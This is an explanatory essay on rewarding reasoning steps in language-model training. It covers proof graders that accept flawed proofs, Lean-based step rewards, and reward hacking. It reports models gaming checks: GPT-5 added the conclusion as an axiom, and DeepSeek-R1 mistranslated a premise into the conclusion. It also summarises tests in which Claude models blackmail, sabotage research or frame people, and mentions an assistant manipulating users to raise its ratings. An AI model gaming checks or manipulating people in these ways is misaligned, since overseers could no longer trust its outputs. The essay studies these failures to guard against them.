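A model that writes a worthless proof and presents it as perfect earns no reward. If it scores the proof 0 and accurately explains what is wrong, it earns 0.24. If it writes a flawless proof and recognises it as flawless, it earns 1. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this rewards the model for admitting failure. But if the grader gives a fatally flawed proof full marks, the model can earn 1 by claiming the proof is perfect, and only 0.76 by honestly scoring it 0.

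As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. DeepSeek had the grader read each new proof many times and used further checks to discard reported problems that weren't real. A proof received the lowest score that enough of the confirmed readings supported, or 1 if no reading found a real problem. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced human ones entirely.

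With a large amount of computing, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the grader's scores. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can produce sound written proofs. It is less clear how much of the success came from the reward, because the model kept revising a pool of candidate proofs until one passed 64 separate readings or the model had completed 16 rounds.

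### How often graders accept bad proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as graders on Olympiad-level proofs that experts had already marked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A grader that accepts everything scores 50%. The models' average scores ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points and made models generally more likely to reject correct proofs.

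When graders accepted flawed proofs, they often either repeated the bad step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and passed the proof as if it had contained that argument. Rewards from graders that supply missing arguments would teach a model that it can leave out the difficult part.

Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. It found twelve that together led another open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to the actual error in all but 3 of 140 flawed proofs. The model found 108 of the errors with the strictest prompt alone. One of the twelve uses the repair habit by telling the grader to fix the proof and to mark it wrong if it needed fixing. Some of these prompts also made the model reject correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them, so the researchers built a less strict set and accepted a proof only if at least eight of twelve verdicts were favorable.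 This improved the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points.

These failures limit what repeated readings like DeepSeek's can achieve. If a grader has a 5% chance of noticing an error each time, 64 independent readings will catch it about 96% of the time, but all 64 will miss an error that the grader always repeats or repairs. Training against that grader would favour such errors, so varying the instructions is probably a better safeguard than adding more readings with the same instructions.

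### Rewards for steps with formal proofs

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes the need for a grader's judgement. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to reward parts of a solution to a logic puzzle. In each puzzle, the model must decide from given facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. It argues for each possibility in a separate passage and then chooses. It must attempt a Lean proof in both the "true" and "false" passages.

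The whole response earns a reward for the right choice and the right format. Each passage also earns its own reward for judging its possibility correctly and agreeing with the rest of the response, and the passages for "true" and "false" earn more if Lean accepts their proofs. The researchers turn each reward into an advantage, as in GRPO, and combine the two for every token in a passage:

token's advantage = advantage of the whole response + λ × advantage of its passage

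where λ sets the weight of the passage reward. This partly answers Karpathy's complaint about outcome rewards, since a bad passage in a response with the right answer can become less probable while the rest becomes more probable.

The full method beat the best rival by between 1.83 and 6.39 percentage points on three small models. Tests on one of them, Qwen3-8B, show where the gain came from:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
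|---|---|
| Original model | 80.70% |
| With puzzles translated into Lean | 90.00% |
| Translated, then trained on random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translated, then trained on final answers | 92.70% |
| Translated, then trained with passage rewards too | 93.67% |
| Full method, which also repairs failed proofs during the test | 96.53% |

Translation made the largest difference. Rewarding the passages as well as the answers added only about one point over rewarding answers alone. Random rewards again did almost as well as accurate ones on a Qwen model. The passage rewards still had a strong influence, since swapping the rewards for "true" and "false" lowered accuracy to 72.75%. But all these figures measure final choices, so they do not show that the passages became sounder.

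### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof is the strongest case for checking the reasoning, because Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is. But Lean does not check whether the formal statement being proved means the same as the original question.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit this gap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate the premises of 303 English logic puzzles into Lean axioms, then prove or disprove each conclusion. A model could cheat by writing the conclusion as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial.

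When one model did both the translation and the proof, the researchers found no systematic cheating. When the models could choose their answer, they often chose "uncertain", and when they answered true or false, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. In other runs, the researchers told the models which answer to prove and sometimes hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still usually reported failure when the assigned answer was wrong. Of the 124 wrong answers the researchers examined closely, 77% rested on faithful translations.

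Splitting the work into two stages, with the translation fixed before the proof began, produced more problems. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, usually after a first proof had failed, and more than half of the added axioms were the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage.

In one puzzle, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another premise linking the place to the event. GPT-5 translated the sentences faithfully, could not prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise so that it was identical to the conclusion, although it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Its answer, "true", was correct and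 its formal proof was valid, but the proof depended on the mistranslation, so this is close to a false positive.

A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages. Mistranslations are much harder to catch. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed this one, and in another puzzle it missed that DeepSeek-R1 had mistranslated a design "by Max" as a design that Max adores.

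The models' general restraint is reassuring, but the experiment did not train them on whether Lean accepted their proofs. Training that rewarded acceptance could reinforce even an occasional unfaithful translation. The risk is smaller when people write or read the formal statement. Mathematicians can inspect the statement about the exponent of matrix multiplication once, and the check then covers all of OpenAI's formal proof, but nobody can inspect a new translation for every question in a large training run. After repairs, VeriLogic's translations passed Lean's check 99.6% of the time, which shows that they were well formed but not that they were faithful.

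### Training on reasons

Another approach is to train a model on good reasons, hoping it will apply them elsewhere. The best evidence comes from research on models' conduct rather than the truth of their outputs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests built on fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

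The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they then used responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed acceptable actions, so the stated reasons seem to account for much of the difference. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations.

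In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on it achieved the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. However, the responses had to be good. Without a final rewrite that brought each response closer to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Better reasons and better responses generally came together in this dataset, so it cannot fully separate their effects.

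A smaller experiment from Anthropic isolates the role of reasons more clearly. Two models received documents explaining the same cheese preferences, one set by affordability and the other by pro-American values. Both models then trained on identical examples of those preferences. Each extended its preferences to new cases according to the explanation it had received, so the examples alone could not have determined which reason a model learned.

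It is an open question whether teaching reasons would make mathematical or scientific reasoning sounder. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

### Whether each new check can be gamed

A process reward still rewards a model for passing a check, so critics can object that the model may learn to write steps that look sound to a grader, just as it may learn to write answers that pass. Adding a second grader to check the first doesn't solve this, because the model may learn to satisfy both.

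Much of the evidence supports this objection. DeepSeek needed its second grader because the first could earn full reward with invented flaws. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward left the number of unsound solutions unchanged, and a reward for causal importance can go to a model that merely depends on some text being present. In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, Wang, Gao and Ke (2025) reward a model for restoring missing steps in an existing solution. The score depends on how closely the new text matches the original, so a valid alternative can lose points.

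*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using trained graders to check steps brings back the weaknesses that program checks had removed from answer grading. It proposes checking steps with programs too, based on the type of output each step should produce. This is harder to game, but confirming that a step returned a list of dates does not show that the dates are correct.

But an imperfect check can still change which solutions training favours. In the earlier made-up example, sound solutions succeeded 60% of the time and a shortcut 80%, so the shortcut eventually took over. Suppose a solution must now also pass a grader that accepts 90% of sound solutions and 60% of those that use the shortcut. Sound solutions then earn the reward 54% of the time and the shortcut 48%, so training favours the sound solutions instead.

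The critic can answer that the model will learn a better shortcut in training. If the model sometimes writes a version that the grader accepts 90% of the time, that version earns the reward 72% of the time, and training favors it again. A further check helps only if it rejects this version more often than it rejects sound solutions, so adding checks that miss the same errors achieves little. But the series of checks can end, because Lean determines whether a formal proof is valid, and a person can determine whether a short formal statement means what it should.

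Most work outside mathematics has no such stopping point. Uesato and colleagues point out that engineers can reward a chip layout for using little power without knowing how to design one, but rewarding the individual design decisions requires expert knowledge of what makes each one good. They also expect outcome and process rewards to diverge more outside mathematics, because bad steps can improve the measured result there. For example, an assistant might manipulate users into giving higher satisfaction ratings. Rewarding good steps would be most valuable in cases like this, where it is also hardest to do.
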